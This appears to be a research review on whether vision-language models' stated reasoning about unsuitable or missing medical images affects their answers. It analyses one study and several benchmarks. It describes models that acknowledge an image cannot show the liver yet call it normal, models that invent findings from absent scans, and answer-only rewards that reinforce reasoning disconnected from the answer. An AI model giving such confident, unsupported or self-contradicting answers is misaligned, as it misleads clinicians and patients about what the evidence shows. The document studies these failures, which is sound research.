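# Whether a vision-language model's stated reasoning about an unsuitable image carries through to its answer

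## What it means for reasoning to carry through to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. One standard task is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image. Many VLMs first write out a passage of reasoning, known as a reasoning trace or chain-of-thought. Sometimes that passage says the image cannot settle the question, but the model still gives a confident answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) includes a case in which a model wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver and then called the liver normal. Reasoning carries through to an answer when a written conclusion that the image cannot settle the question changes what the model answers.

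### From image to trace to answer

A typical VLM is built around a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) describes how developers adapt the language model to images. A separate network, the visual encoder, extracts the content of the image, and another component converts the result into a sequence of vectors in the format the language model uses for words. These vectors come before those for the question. The language model then produces its output one token at a time, and at each step a mechanism called attention combines information from the image, the question and the text written so far.

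The trace is the earlier part of the model's output. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) used a now familiar template that requires the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model draws a trace t from the distribution p(t | image, question) and then an answer y from p(y | image, question, t). The trace is one of three inputs to the answer, and nothing in this procedure requires the answer to agree with it. The words "this film cannot show the liver" make "cannot tell" a more probable answer only if the model has learned that connection in training.

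A vision-language model keeps the image and the question among its inputs until the last token, so it can answer from them directly, without depending on the reasoning trace. Some formal descriptions omit this direct route. *Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a description of the image followed by reasoning that depends on the description and the question. In that idealised pipeline, the image can affect the answer only through words.

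Parcalabescu and Frank found signs that a VLM's explanation and its answer rely on image and text to different degrees. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each piece of image and text contributed to the output of four open VLMs. Text contributed more than the image in every task, but the image contributed a larger share to explanations than to answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by present standards, so these effects may differ in size in current systems.

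### Why training scores only the answer

Much of the training that produces long traces is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each output with a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a function that checks the output against something known, such as the correct answer to a sum. Training maximises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour.

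The score for a VLM is usually binary. Lu and colleagues describe a program that extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several outputs for the same image and question, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight outputs are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right output gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. That value applies to every token in the output, in both the trace and the answer.

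Suppose that in one of the eight traces the model objects to the image, then guesses an answer that matches the key. The whole output gets +1, which reinforces both making the objection and ignoring it. If the model instead objects and then declines to answer, the output gets −1, provided the key contains a substantive answer. If every training image suits its question, declining is never rewarded.

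Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unscored because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The approach spread because the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also went through supervised training and a further round aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, so "answer-only" describes only part of its training.

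According to *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the weakness of rewarding models that handle images for correct answers is that they can earn the reward even when their reasoning does not support the answer. Lu and colleagues identify language priors, which are regularities in how people word questions and answers, as one source of such answers. In the standard example, given by Parcalabescu and Frank, a model can often answer "How many ...?" correctly without using the image if "two" is the most common answer to such questions in the dataset.

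On problems too hard to answer without working, however, training indirectly favours useful traces, because outputs that contain them are right more often. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this effect in a small text-only model trained on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each trace short at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. After RLVR, the trace mattered less than before on 19 of the 40 tasks. It mattered reliably more only where accuracy had risen by over 50 points. On tasks where the trace ended up with little influence, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. A yes-or-no question about a scan, where a guess is right half the time, looks more like those tasks than like hard mathematics, though this extrapolates from text puzzles.

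### What makes an image unsuitable

An unsuitable image cannot support an answer to the question asked. Medicine has four main kinds of unsuitable image. One involves the imaging modality, the technique that produced the image, such as X-ray, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or ultrasound.

| Kind | Example | How a reader could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong modality | A plain X-ray for a question about fat in the liver | From the look of the image, given knowledge of what each technique shows |
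| Wrong body part | A knee X-ray for a question about a wrist | From the anatomy |
| Wrong patient or case | Another patient's abdominal CT | Often only from a label, a date or a clash with the written history |
| Blank or missing | A plain grey square, or no file at all | From the lack of any content |

Holding a model to the same standard on all four kinds would be unfair. A radiologist may be unable to tell that a technically perfect CT is of the wrong patient, and a model that answers from that scan has not overlooked anything visible, whereas a model that answers from a grey square has. The kinds also overlap. For example, a chest X-ray offered as evidence about the liver is the wrong modality and is centred on the wrong part of the body.

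Doctors have long had written guidance on which image suits which question. The American College of Radiology (ACR) set up a task force in 1993 to help referring physicians choose, and its panels now rate each procedure from 1 to 9 for a given clinical situation. Scores of 7 to 9 mean "usually appropriate" and scores of 1 to 3 "usually not appropriate". ACR's *Abnormal Liver Function Tests* covers four situations, and small changes in the question affect the ratings. If certain liver enzymes are mildly raised, abdominal ultrasound is usually appropriate and CT with injected contrast is usually not. Contrast CT also becomes usually appropriate when the same enzymes are moderately or severely raised. Plain X-rays are not on any of the four lists, or on those in the ACR criteria for jaundice. Since 2014 the European Society of Radiology has worked with the ACR on a European version, according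 to *Methodology for ESR iGuide content* (2019).

These ratings concern which test to order, so they weigh benefit against risk, including radiation. A contrast CT may show the liver very well even if it should not have been ordered. For an image that already exists, the relevant question is only whether it can show what is being asked about.

A chest X-ray shows a little of the liver, indirectly. The liver lies under the right half of the diaphragm, and Radiology Assistant's *Chest X-Ray* explains that the line of the diaphragm on the film is the boundary between air in the lungs and soft tissue in the abdomen. A large abscess or tumour in the liver can push that line upwards, but so can disease in the chest or the diaphragm itself, so *Elevated Right Hemidiaphragm* treats the sign as a reason for further investigation. Calcified cysts sometimes show too, but fat in the liver and most liver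 tumours do not. Saiman, in *Imaging Tests of the Liver and Gallbladder*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, recommends ultrasound to screen for liver masses and prefers MRI for diffuse conditions such as fatty liver. Saiman considers even plain X-rays of the abdomen generally unhelpful for disorders of the liver and bile ducts.

The film can occasionally give reason to suspect a liver problem, but it can hardly ever justify calling the liver normal. A good reply could therefore mention the position of the diaphragm and still decline to say whether the liver is healthy.

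### Notice, say, act

Handling an unsuitable image well takes three steps. First, the model notices the problem. "Notices" here means only that the model's internal state differs from the state a suitable image would produce, and implies nothing about awareness. Second, the model acknowledges the problem in the trace or the reply. Third, it acts on the problem, normally by declining to give a substantive answer because the image does not support one.

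The process can fail at each step. If the model doesn't notice the problem, it may describe a scan that is not there or read findings into an unrelated one. A reply that treats an absent or unrelated image as the evidence asked about is called a mirage. The model may also register the mismatch internally but not mention it, so a reader of the text would wrongly conclude that it had missed the problem. This report is about a later failure, in which the model acknowledges the problem in writing but gives the same answer it would have given without the acknowledgment.

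A model may also acknowledge a problem without having detected one. If it has learned to write "imaging has limitations" about every scan, the phrase is not evidence that it detected a wrong image. To check for this, an evaluator can supply a suitable image and see whether the warning disappears. Declining needs the same check, because a model that declined every question would pass any test made up entirely of wrong images. Declining when the image is suitable is called false abstention, and a rate of correct declining means little without the false abstention rate.

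### Consistency, causal faithfulness and grounding

Researchers use three properties to judge whether a model's reasoning carries through to its answer, and a reply can have one without the others. In an invented example, someone asks whether a wrist is broken and attaches an X-ray of a knee. The model writes that the image shows a knee, that a knee X-ray cannot show a wrist, and that the wrist is probably intact because no break is visible, and then answers "No".

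This reply passes the test of reasoning-answer consistency, which checks only whether the trace's conclusion ("Probably intact") agrees with the answer ("No"). The reasoning in the trace is still faulty, because the model drops its own objection one step after making it. The test misses this because it compares only the trace's last judgment with the answer. At scale, this check is usually done by an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output.

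An answer has visual grounding if it depends on what the image shows. One test is to replace the knee image with an X-ray of a plainly broken wrist. If the model still answers "No", the reply fails the test. A single swap proves little, since two different images can have the same correct answer, so Zafar and colleagues replace the right image with another across many questions and count how often the answers change.

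A trace is causally faithful if it influences the answer. The test keeps the image unchanged and edits the trace's last step to read "so the question cannot be answered". If the model now declines, the trace influenced the answer, and the original reply was consistent and causally faithful even though nothing in the image supported it. If the model still answers "No", the trace had no influence. Yu and colleagues define the extreme case formally, saying that a trace has no causal importance when the answer is statistically independent of it, given the question. They also distinguish causal importance from legibility, because a trace can be easy to check without influencing the answer, or can influence the answer while being too vague to follow.

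Papers use different terms for this. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the trace and the answer, and they state that this is weaker than showing what caused the answer. One of their examples lacks even this agreement, because the model picks the correct option after a trace that asserts the opposite.

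### Origins in text-only research

Researchers were asking whether written reasoning reflects what produced an answer before reasoning VLMs existed. Later work adapted tests from two 2023 studies of text-only models, both described by Parcalabescu and Frank. Turpin and colleagues added a biasing phrase to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model switched to A and the explanation didn't mention the phrase. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing part of it with filler, or rewording it. If the answer stayed the same after the first three kinds of change, it evidently had not depended on the affected text.

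In Turpin's experiment, the explanation omitted something that influenced the answer, whereas with the unsuitable image, the trace includes something that the answer does not reflect. The two failures need different tests, and a model could be prone to one but not the other.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's trace omits a hint that the model used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts later experiments in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the opposing view that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That view is at least coherent, since the steps a model writes down may all have contributed to its answer even if the list is incomplete. Parcalabescu and Frank have a more basic objection to tests that edit the input or the trace. They call these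 tests of self-consistency, not of faithfulness, because they only compare a model's answers with and without the edit and do not examine its inner workings. The results are also hard to interpret, because different tests applied to the same models and data have given faithfulness scores from 0% to 100%.

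## The liver question put to a chest X-ray: one case and the study around it

Zafar and colleagues showed two versions of the same VLM an abdominal CT scan and asked, "Is the liver normal?" Both said it was. The researchers then replaced the scan with a chest X-ray and repeated the question. Both versions wrote that a chest X-ray is a poor way to examine a liver, but only one declined to answer, while the other still called the liver normal. The researchers named this the "Modality Skeptic Paradox" and used it to illustrate a study of 400 medical questions.

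Both models derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Both had further training by RLVR on medical questions. The one that declined, the image-text checkpoint, had trained on questions with images. The other, the text-only checkpoint, had trained on questions without any. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's parameters.)

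### What each model wrote

The image-text checkpoint wrote that "a chest X-ray is not the appropriate modality for evaluating the liver". Its trace remained consistent with this to the end, concluding that "we cannot definitively say that the liver is normal" and that a firm assessment needs another kind of scan.

The text-only checkpoint reached its verdict in four steps:

1. A chest X-ray "does not provide a detailed view of the liver", for which doctors usually turn to ultrasound, CT or MRI.
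2. On this film the liver looks normal in size and shape, without obvious enlargement or abnormal density.
3. The diaphragm is in its normal position, which also points to a normal liver.
4. The film offers limited information, and on that basis the liver appears normal.

The reasoning breaks down between steps 1 and 2. The model writes that the film gives no detailed view of the liver, then reports details such as the organ's density. Step 3 is better supported, because a chest film does show the diaphragm, but a diaphragm in its normal place cannot rule out liver disease. In step 4 the model repeats its reservation in a qualifying phrase but does not change its verdict.

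The model therefore contradicted itself within the trace, and its answer agrees with the trace's last sentence but conflicts with the first. Zafar and colleagues take the example as proof that the model's decision is "decoupled from the visual information". Their Cohere Labs blog post, *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, goes further and calls the reasoning and the answer "completely decoupled", a description the published text doesn't support. An LLM judge that compared only the trace's conclusion with the answer would miss the failure. To catch it, a judge would have to compare the steps of the trace with one another.

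The two checkpoints also raised slightly different objections. The one that declined made the stronger objection, because "not the appropriate modality" rules out any verdict, while "no detailed view" leaves room for a rough one. The published example gives only extracts from the traces and omits what each checkpoint put between its answer markers. If the question allowed only "yes" or "no", the image-text checkpoint may have declined in its trace and still answered "No".

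The example also cannot establish why the text-only checkpoint answered as it did. The checkpoint may have arrived at "normal" from the wording of the question alone, with the trace having no effect on the answer. Or it may have learned a pattern common in medical prose, a caveat followed by an assessment, and then answered from the assessment. Telling these apart would take a test of causal faithfulness, which the researchers did not run.

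### Where the checkpoints came from

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained and released both checkpoints in *MedVLThinker*. They started with 23,493 multiple-choice questions from medical exams for the text-only checkpoint, and with PMC-VQA, 176,948 questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from figures and captions in journal articles, for the image-text one. They had a smaller Qwen model try every question 16 times and discarded those it never got right or got right seven times or more. That left 16,512 text questions and 115,456 image questions. They trained for five passes through the text questions and one pass through the image questions.

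The training reward depended only on the format and the final answer, and every question had a correct answer. Declining to answer, as the image-text checkpoint did with the chest X-ray, therefore never earned a reward.

The two checkpoints interested Zafar and colleagues because the one given RLVR on text alone had scored higher on questions about images. Across six benchmarks of questions about medical images, Huang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.9% for the text-only checkpoint, 53.7% for the image-text checkpoint and 53.5% for the model before RLVR. Huang's team blamed the quality of the automatically written PMC-VQA questions. Zafar's team suspected the benchmarks, reasoning that if a model can answer many questions from their wording, it needs no practice with images to score well. Both explanations could be true, and comparing these two checkpoints cannot separate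 them, because the training sets differ in origin, quality and size as well as in whether they contain images.

### The swap test and its measures

The study compared three models: the two checkpoints and the base model, meaning Qwen2.5-VL-7B without medical training. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. PathVQA covers microscope images of tissue, PMC-VQA covers figures from journals, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD cover radiology. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

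- **Real:** the image that belongs to the question.
- **Blank:** a plain grey square.
- **Shuffled:** another image, picked at random from the same benchmark.

That makes 3,600 replies. The models always output the most probable next token, so a change of answer between conditions reflects the change of image rather than random sampling.

The study's first two measures are differences in accuracy:

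Visual Reliance Score (VRS) = accuracy with real images − accuracy with shuffled images

Blank Drop (BD) = accuracy with real images − accuracy with blank images

The third, Image Sensitivity (IS), is the share of questions on which the model's answer to the real image differs from its answer to the shuffled one, whether or not either answer is correct.

The fourth measure, the Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR), also uses the trace. A program searches the trace for words of visual observation, such as "shows", "upper" or "irregular", and ignores phrases that repeat the question. A trace that passes contains what the researchers call a novel visual claim. HVRR is the share of all replies in which the trace makes such a claim and the answer stays the same when the image changes:

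HVRR = P(visual claim and answer(real) = answer(shuffled))

On VQA-RAD, for example, the image-text checkpoint's traces contained visual claims in 69 of 100 replies, and in 48 of those the answer did not change with the image. HVRR, which is a share of all replies, is therefore 48%. Those 48 replies are 69.6% of the replies with visual claims. IS was 29%, so the rest of the table can be filled in by subtraction.

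| Image-text checkpoint, VQA-RAD | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace makes a visual claim | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| Trace makes no visual claim | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The second row shows that when the trace made no visual claim, the answer stayed the same in 23 of 31 cases (74%), so the model was no more likely to ignore the image when it did make one. The same holds across the four benchmarks, where this checkpoint kept its answer on 60.2% of all questions and 60.9% of those with visual claims. HVRR is therefore close to the product of how often a model uses visual words and how often its answer stays the same, and it adds little information beyond IS.

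It also does not test whether any claim is true. The program reads only the traces written for real images, so a model that describes a CT scan accurately and answers correctly can still count as having hallucinated if it gives the same answer for another patient's scan.

HVRR ranged from 38% to 43% across the three models. The denominator in the paper's formula and tables is all replies, but Cohere Labs describes HVRR as a share of the visual claims, and the paper's text contains a similar error. Among replies with visual claims, 53% to 61% had unchanged answers.

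### The results

| Mean of four benchmarks | Base model | Text-only checkpoint | Image-text checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real images | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, blank images | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, shuffled images | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual Reliance Score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Blank Drop | 13.0 points | 11.5 points | 12.5 points |
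| Image Sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Replies with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Unchanged answers among replies with a claim | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR raised accuracy while weakening visual grounding. The averages fit that conclusion only for the image-text checkpoint. The text-only checkpoint was no more accurate than the base model and changed its answers slightly more often. The chest X-ray case is also the opposite of what the averages suggest, since the model that declined to answer has the lowest average image sensitivity of the three and the model that answered anyway has the highest.

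The results by benchmark vary widely. In the next table, accuracy and IS are percentages, and VRS and BD are percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Real | Blank | Shuffled | VRS | BD | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | Base | 62 | 48 | 62 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| | Text-only | 56 | 52 | 65 | −9 | 4 | 46 |
| | Image-text | 60 | 48 | 56 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| PMC-VQA | Base | 50 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 63 |
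| | Text-only | 44 | 30 | 25 | 19 | 14 | 65 |
| | Image-text | 57 | 48 | 44 | 13 | 9 | 55 |
| SLAKE | Base | 60 | 53 | 43 | 17 | 7 | 45 |
| | Text-only | 62 | 46 | 44 | 18 | 16 | 47 |
| | Image-text | 55 | 45 | 49 | 6 | 10 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD | Base | 54 | 44 | 45 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| | Text-only | 63 | 51 | 49 | 14 | 12 | 42 |
| | Image-text | 63 | 44 | 46 | 17 | 19 | 29 |

### Did accuracy rise?

The evidence for the reported rise in accuracy is weak. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the same accuracies and finds no statistically significant gain for either checkpoint.

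Results on the full test sets are even less favourable. On VQA-RAD, Huang and colleagues measured 68.8% for the base model, 64.7% for the text-only checkpoint and 63.5% for the image-text checkpoint. In the sample of 100 questions, the base model scored lowest, at 54%, while both checkpoints scored 63%. The base model's gap of almost 15 points is too large to come from the choice of questions alone, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed too. Averaged over the same four benchmarks, the full-set scores are 62.3% for the base model, 62.0% for the text-only checkpoint and 60.6% for the image-text checkpoint.

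PMC-VQA is the exception, where the image-text checkpoint gained about six points over the base model on the full test set and seven in the sample. The checkpoint had trained on other PMC-VQA questions.

### How much the models answered from the wording

The evidence for shortcuts is also strongest on PMC-VQA. With a grey square in place of the image, the base model scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the image-text checkpoint scored 48%. RLVR on this dataset raised accuracy by seven points with the real image and by 19 points with the grey square, so much of what the checkpoint learned did not depend on the image.

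Part of that may come from a preference for certain answer positions, such as option B, rather than knowledge of how questions relate to answers. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) leaves its fine-tuned models out of a no-image test because training on answers alone can strengthen such a preference when the correct options are unevenly distributed. A position bias would still let a model score without the image.

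The follow-up added a condition with no image, not even a grey square. The image-text checkpoint scored 54.8%, only four points below its score with real images. The text-only checkpoint scored 47.0% and the base model 34.5%. If three of the benchmarks consist mainly of yes-or-no questions and PMC-VQA has four options, guessing would score about 44%. The image-text checkpoint scored well above that, which is stronger evidence that it answered from text than anything in the original study. The base model scored well below it, possibly because it declined some questions or gave answers the scoring program could not read.

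On the other three benchmarks, the blank-image results are weaker evidence than Zafar and colleagues take them to be. The accuracies of 48% to 52% on PathVQA are about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, so they do not confirm, as the study claims, that the questions contain usable cues. *PathoJev* (2026) gives better evidence that they do. It reports that a pathology model with 27 billion parameters scores 95.1% on PathVQA with images and 86.2% without. The three models in the liver study do not seem to have made much use of these cues when the image was blank.

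The same problem affects a prominent claim about VQA-RAD. The text-only checkpoint kept 81% of its accuracy when the image was blank (51% against 63%), and the researchers present this as definitive evidence of a text-only route to the answer. The base model also kept 81% (44% against 54%). A model that scored 63% with images and guessed with 50% accuracy without them would keep 79%. The researchers describe 51% as the highest blank-image accuracy in the study, but their table also lists 52% and 53%.

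A small Blank Drop can reflect a weak model. A model that scores 63% on yes-or-no questions can lose only 13 points before it reaches chance, even if it relies heavily on the image. *MedLVR* (2026) reports drops of 27 to 34 points on VQA-RAD for other medical VLMs, compared with 10 to 19 here, but those models probably had higher accuracy to begin with.

### The negative score on PathVQA

On PathVQA, the text-only checkpoint scored higher with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). Zafar and colleagues report this VRS of −0.09 in their abstract and attribute it to learned text patterns that the correct image disrupts. Cohere Labs writes that the model's question-and-answer patterns were so strong that the image became a distraction.

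The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the sample is compatible with no effect and with a small benefit from the right image. The intervals for the other two models also include zero, and the researchers count this as strong evidence that models answer PathVQA from the text. With 100 questions, though, failing to detect reliance on the image is weak evidence that the models don't rely on it. The interval for the image-text checkpoint reaches 0.16, which would be a larger effect than any model's average VRS in the study.

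The explanation also doesn't easily account for the blank-image result. If the text-only checkpoint scored 65% with wrong images by relying on text patterns, it should have scored about the same with blank ones, but it scored 52%.

### What an unchanged answer means

The drop in image sensitivity, from 48.2% for the base model to 39.8% for the image-text checkpoint, is harder to dismiss as chance. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, assuming the two sets of 400 answers are independent. It is less clear what the drop means, because two images can share a correct answer, as scans of two normal livers do. An unchanged answer therefore need not mean that the model ignored the image, although Zafar and colleagues write that the 60.2% of answers that did not change "ignore image content entirely".

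How often this should happen depends on the questions. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) describes how 15 clinical trainees wrote the VQA-RAD questions. Among the original closed questions, 92% are yes-or-no, with 405 "yes" answers and 406 "no". If the answers for swapped images divide just as evenly, a perfect reader would change its answer on about half of all swaps, giving an IS of about 50%. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would score about the same. A fall below 50% could therefore mean that a model uses the image less or that its answers vary less at random.

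Combining IS with VRS helps separate these. If the answer to a yes-or-no question changes, exactly one of the two answers is correct. IS is then the number of changes where the model was correct with the real image plus the number where it was correct with the shuffled image, and VRS is the first number minus the second. If all 100 VQA-RAD questions were yes-or-no, the base model changed 43 answers and was correct with the real image in 26 of those cases and with the shuffled image in 17. The image-text checkpoint changed 29 answers and was correct with the real image in 23 cases and with the shuffled image in six.

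On this reading, the checkpoint changed its answer less often and with better results. Zafar and colleagues describe the same numbers as a collapse of image sensitivity and attribute the higher VRS to better text shortcuts. But a rule based only on wording cannot raise VRS, because it gives the same answer for both images and cancels out in the subtraction. With samples of only 100, the rise in VRS from 9 to 17 points may be chance. The figures for this benchmark don't show whether the checkpoint had become less dependent on images or just steadier, though its no-image scores across all four benchmarks favour the first explanation.

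### What the models were shown

For the liver question, the swapped image was of the wrong modality and centred on the wrong part of the body. But about a third of random swaps keep the same body region, because Lau and colleagues selected 104 head scans, 107 chest X-rays and 104 abdominal CTs for VQA-RAD. A question about the liver would often come with another patient's abdominal CT, which a model could not recognise as the wrong one. The study pools these swaps with those a model could have detected.

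The meaning of "shuffled" is also in some doubt. In the follow-up, Zafar and colleagues report the same shuffled accuracies for all three models but describe the shuffled image as the original cut into patches and rearranged. This description and the earlier one cannot both be right for the same figures. The liver example fits only the earlier one, since rearranging an abdominal CT does not produce a chest X-ray. If the later description is correct for the averages, they measure accuracy on damaged images of the right patient and provide little evidence about wrong images.

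In a third kind of swap, the follow-up replaced each image with the most similar one available. The models' accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The smaller medical drop could reflect either low reliance on the images or scores that were already close to chance before the swap.

### The number nobody counted

None of the study's measures records how often a model writes that an image is unsuitable and then answers anyway. VRS, BD and IS use only the answers. HVRR uses the traces for real images, so it excludes what the model wrote about the chest X-ray in the liver case. The researchers also planned to check 50 wrong answers per model by hand and label each visual claim as grounded, ungrounded or ambiguous. They give no results from that check, and it would not have counted acknowledgments of a wrong image either.

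The three models produced 1,200 replies to shuffled images and 1,200 to blank ones. Someone could mark each trace that contains an objection to the image and check whether the reply declines to answer. Without that count, the liver case shows that a model can produce an objection and still answer, but not how often this happens. The scoring would need a rule for replies that decline, which the paper does not give. It would also need the traces for real images, to show how often each model produces objections to suitable scans.

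## Tests of whether models notice a wrong or missing image and decline

Several research teams have removed or replaced the image and, unlike the liver study, scored the whole reply, including any objection in it. Most of the models they tested still answered much of the time. The published rates from one experiment also show that a model often objected to the image and gave an answer in the same reply, as in the liver case.

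### Early mismatch tests

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, describe a 2024 benchmark, Unsolvable Problem Detection. It shuffled the images and questions of existing tests and checked whether models withheld an answer when the two no longer matched. The Image SWAP test applied the idea to medical VQA in the same year. MedVH, another medical benchmark, combined mismatched images with other traps. According to Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, these included clinically incorrect questions and misleading suggested answers.

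In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (December 2025), Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested models on 203 orthopaedic cases from Chinese hospitals. They paired each written history with an image of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI, and asked for a diagnosis with reasons. A reply passed only if it pointed out the contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 35.0% of cases, Llama-3.2-Vision in 15.3%, GPT-4o in 8.8% and Qwen2-VL in 1.0%.

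These models date from 2024. Every case in the task was a mismatch, so the results cannot show how often the models would object to a correct image. The scoring also checked only whether a model acknowledged the mismatch, not what it said next. A model that pointed out that the image showed a shoulder and then diagnosed a torn knee ligament would apparently have passed.

### Questions with no image

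*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when asked about an image that isn't there. Its Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories from radiology to satellite photographs. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions as plain text, without instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

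GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages. On average across the categories, the frontier models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The replies were often detailed. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report that found the heart and lungs normal. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a large stroke from an MRI scan that did not exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

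Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, to mimic the information that software sends with an image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attack, melanoma and other cancers. Because of this false statement, the results apply best to cases where an upload fails and the model gets no warning.

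The scoring rule counts any reply as a success if it mentions that the image is missing. If a model wrote that it could see no X-ray but that the fracture was probably hairline, the judge would not call the reply a mirage. Phantom-0 therefore measures how often models fail to object, and would miss a failure like the one in the liver case.

### How much accuracy survives without images

The same researchers ran four frontier models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

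These figures are weak evidence about whether the models would have declined, because the prompts required an answer. The multiple-choice prompts included the sentence "You MUST select exactly one answer", and the VQA-RAD prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers to yes-or-no questions. Guessing could also explain part of the retained accuracy, as in the liver study.

Asadi and colleagues publish counts that can be used to calculate the share of accuracy kept without images for three models on three benchmarks. Each cell below gives accuracy without images, accuracy with images and that share.

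| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 43.9%, 65.5% (67% kept) | 49.2%, 65.9% (75% kept) | 37.9%, 77.8% (49% kept) |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8%, 61.5% (71% kept) | 44.9%, 63.5% (71% kept) | 32.1%, 68.8% (47% kept) |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9%, 76.0% (63% kept) | 49.6%, 68.0% (73% kept) | 44.6%, 81.0% (55% kept) |

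Without images, Gemini-3-Pro kept only about half its accuracy, well below the reported average. The paper also states that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. These counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on both biomedical benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts come from a separate step of the study, so they may reflect a different run.

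In that step, the researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without an image, which left 23% to 26% of each benchmark. The models probably got some of the removed questions right by luck, since if three models guess at random on a five-option question, there is a 49% chance that at least one is correct.

In a further experiment, the team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. Working from the wording alone, it outscored the frontier models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that read as if it had examined the X-rays.

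Vision-language models differ greatly in how much they depend on images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Italian medical questions that cannot be answered properly without the picture. In that study, replacing the picture with a blank placeholder lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25%, but lowered three other models' accuracy by less than 10%.

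### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with an explanation. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the notice in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

The researchers infer that the model works in two ways. In one it behaves as if an image exists and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, and in the other it reasons more cautiously from the question. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the added instruction changed several things at once: the model was told that the image was missing, and was asked to guess and to give reasons.

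Still, the result bears on whether an acknowledgment can affect an answer, because the model answered differently when the user wrote that the image was missing and asked it to guess. But a model may give less weight to the same words when it writes them itself.

### Noise, a cat and another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues audited eight open systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were VLMs, and the other three, included for comparison, used only text or only images. For 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers removed the X-ray or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

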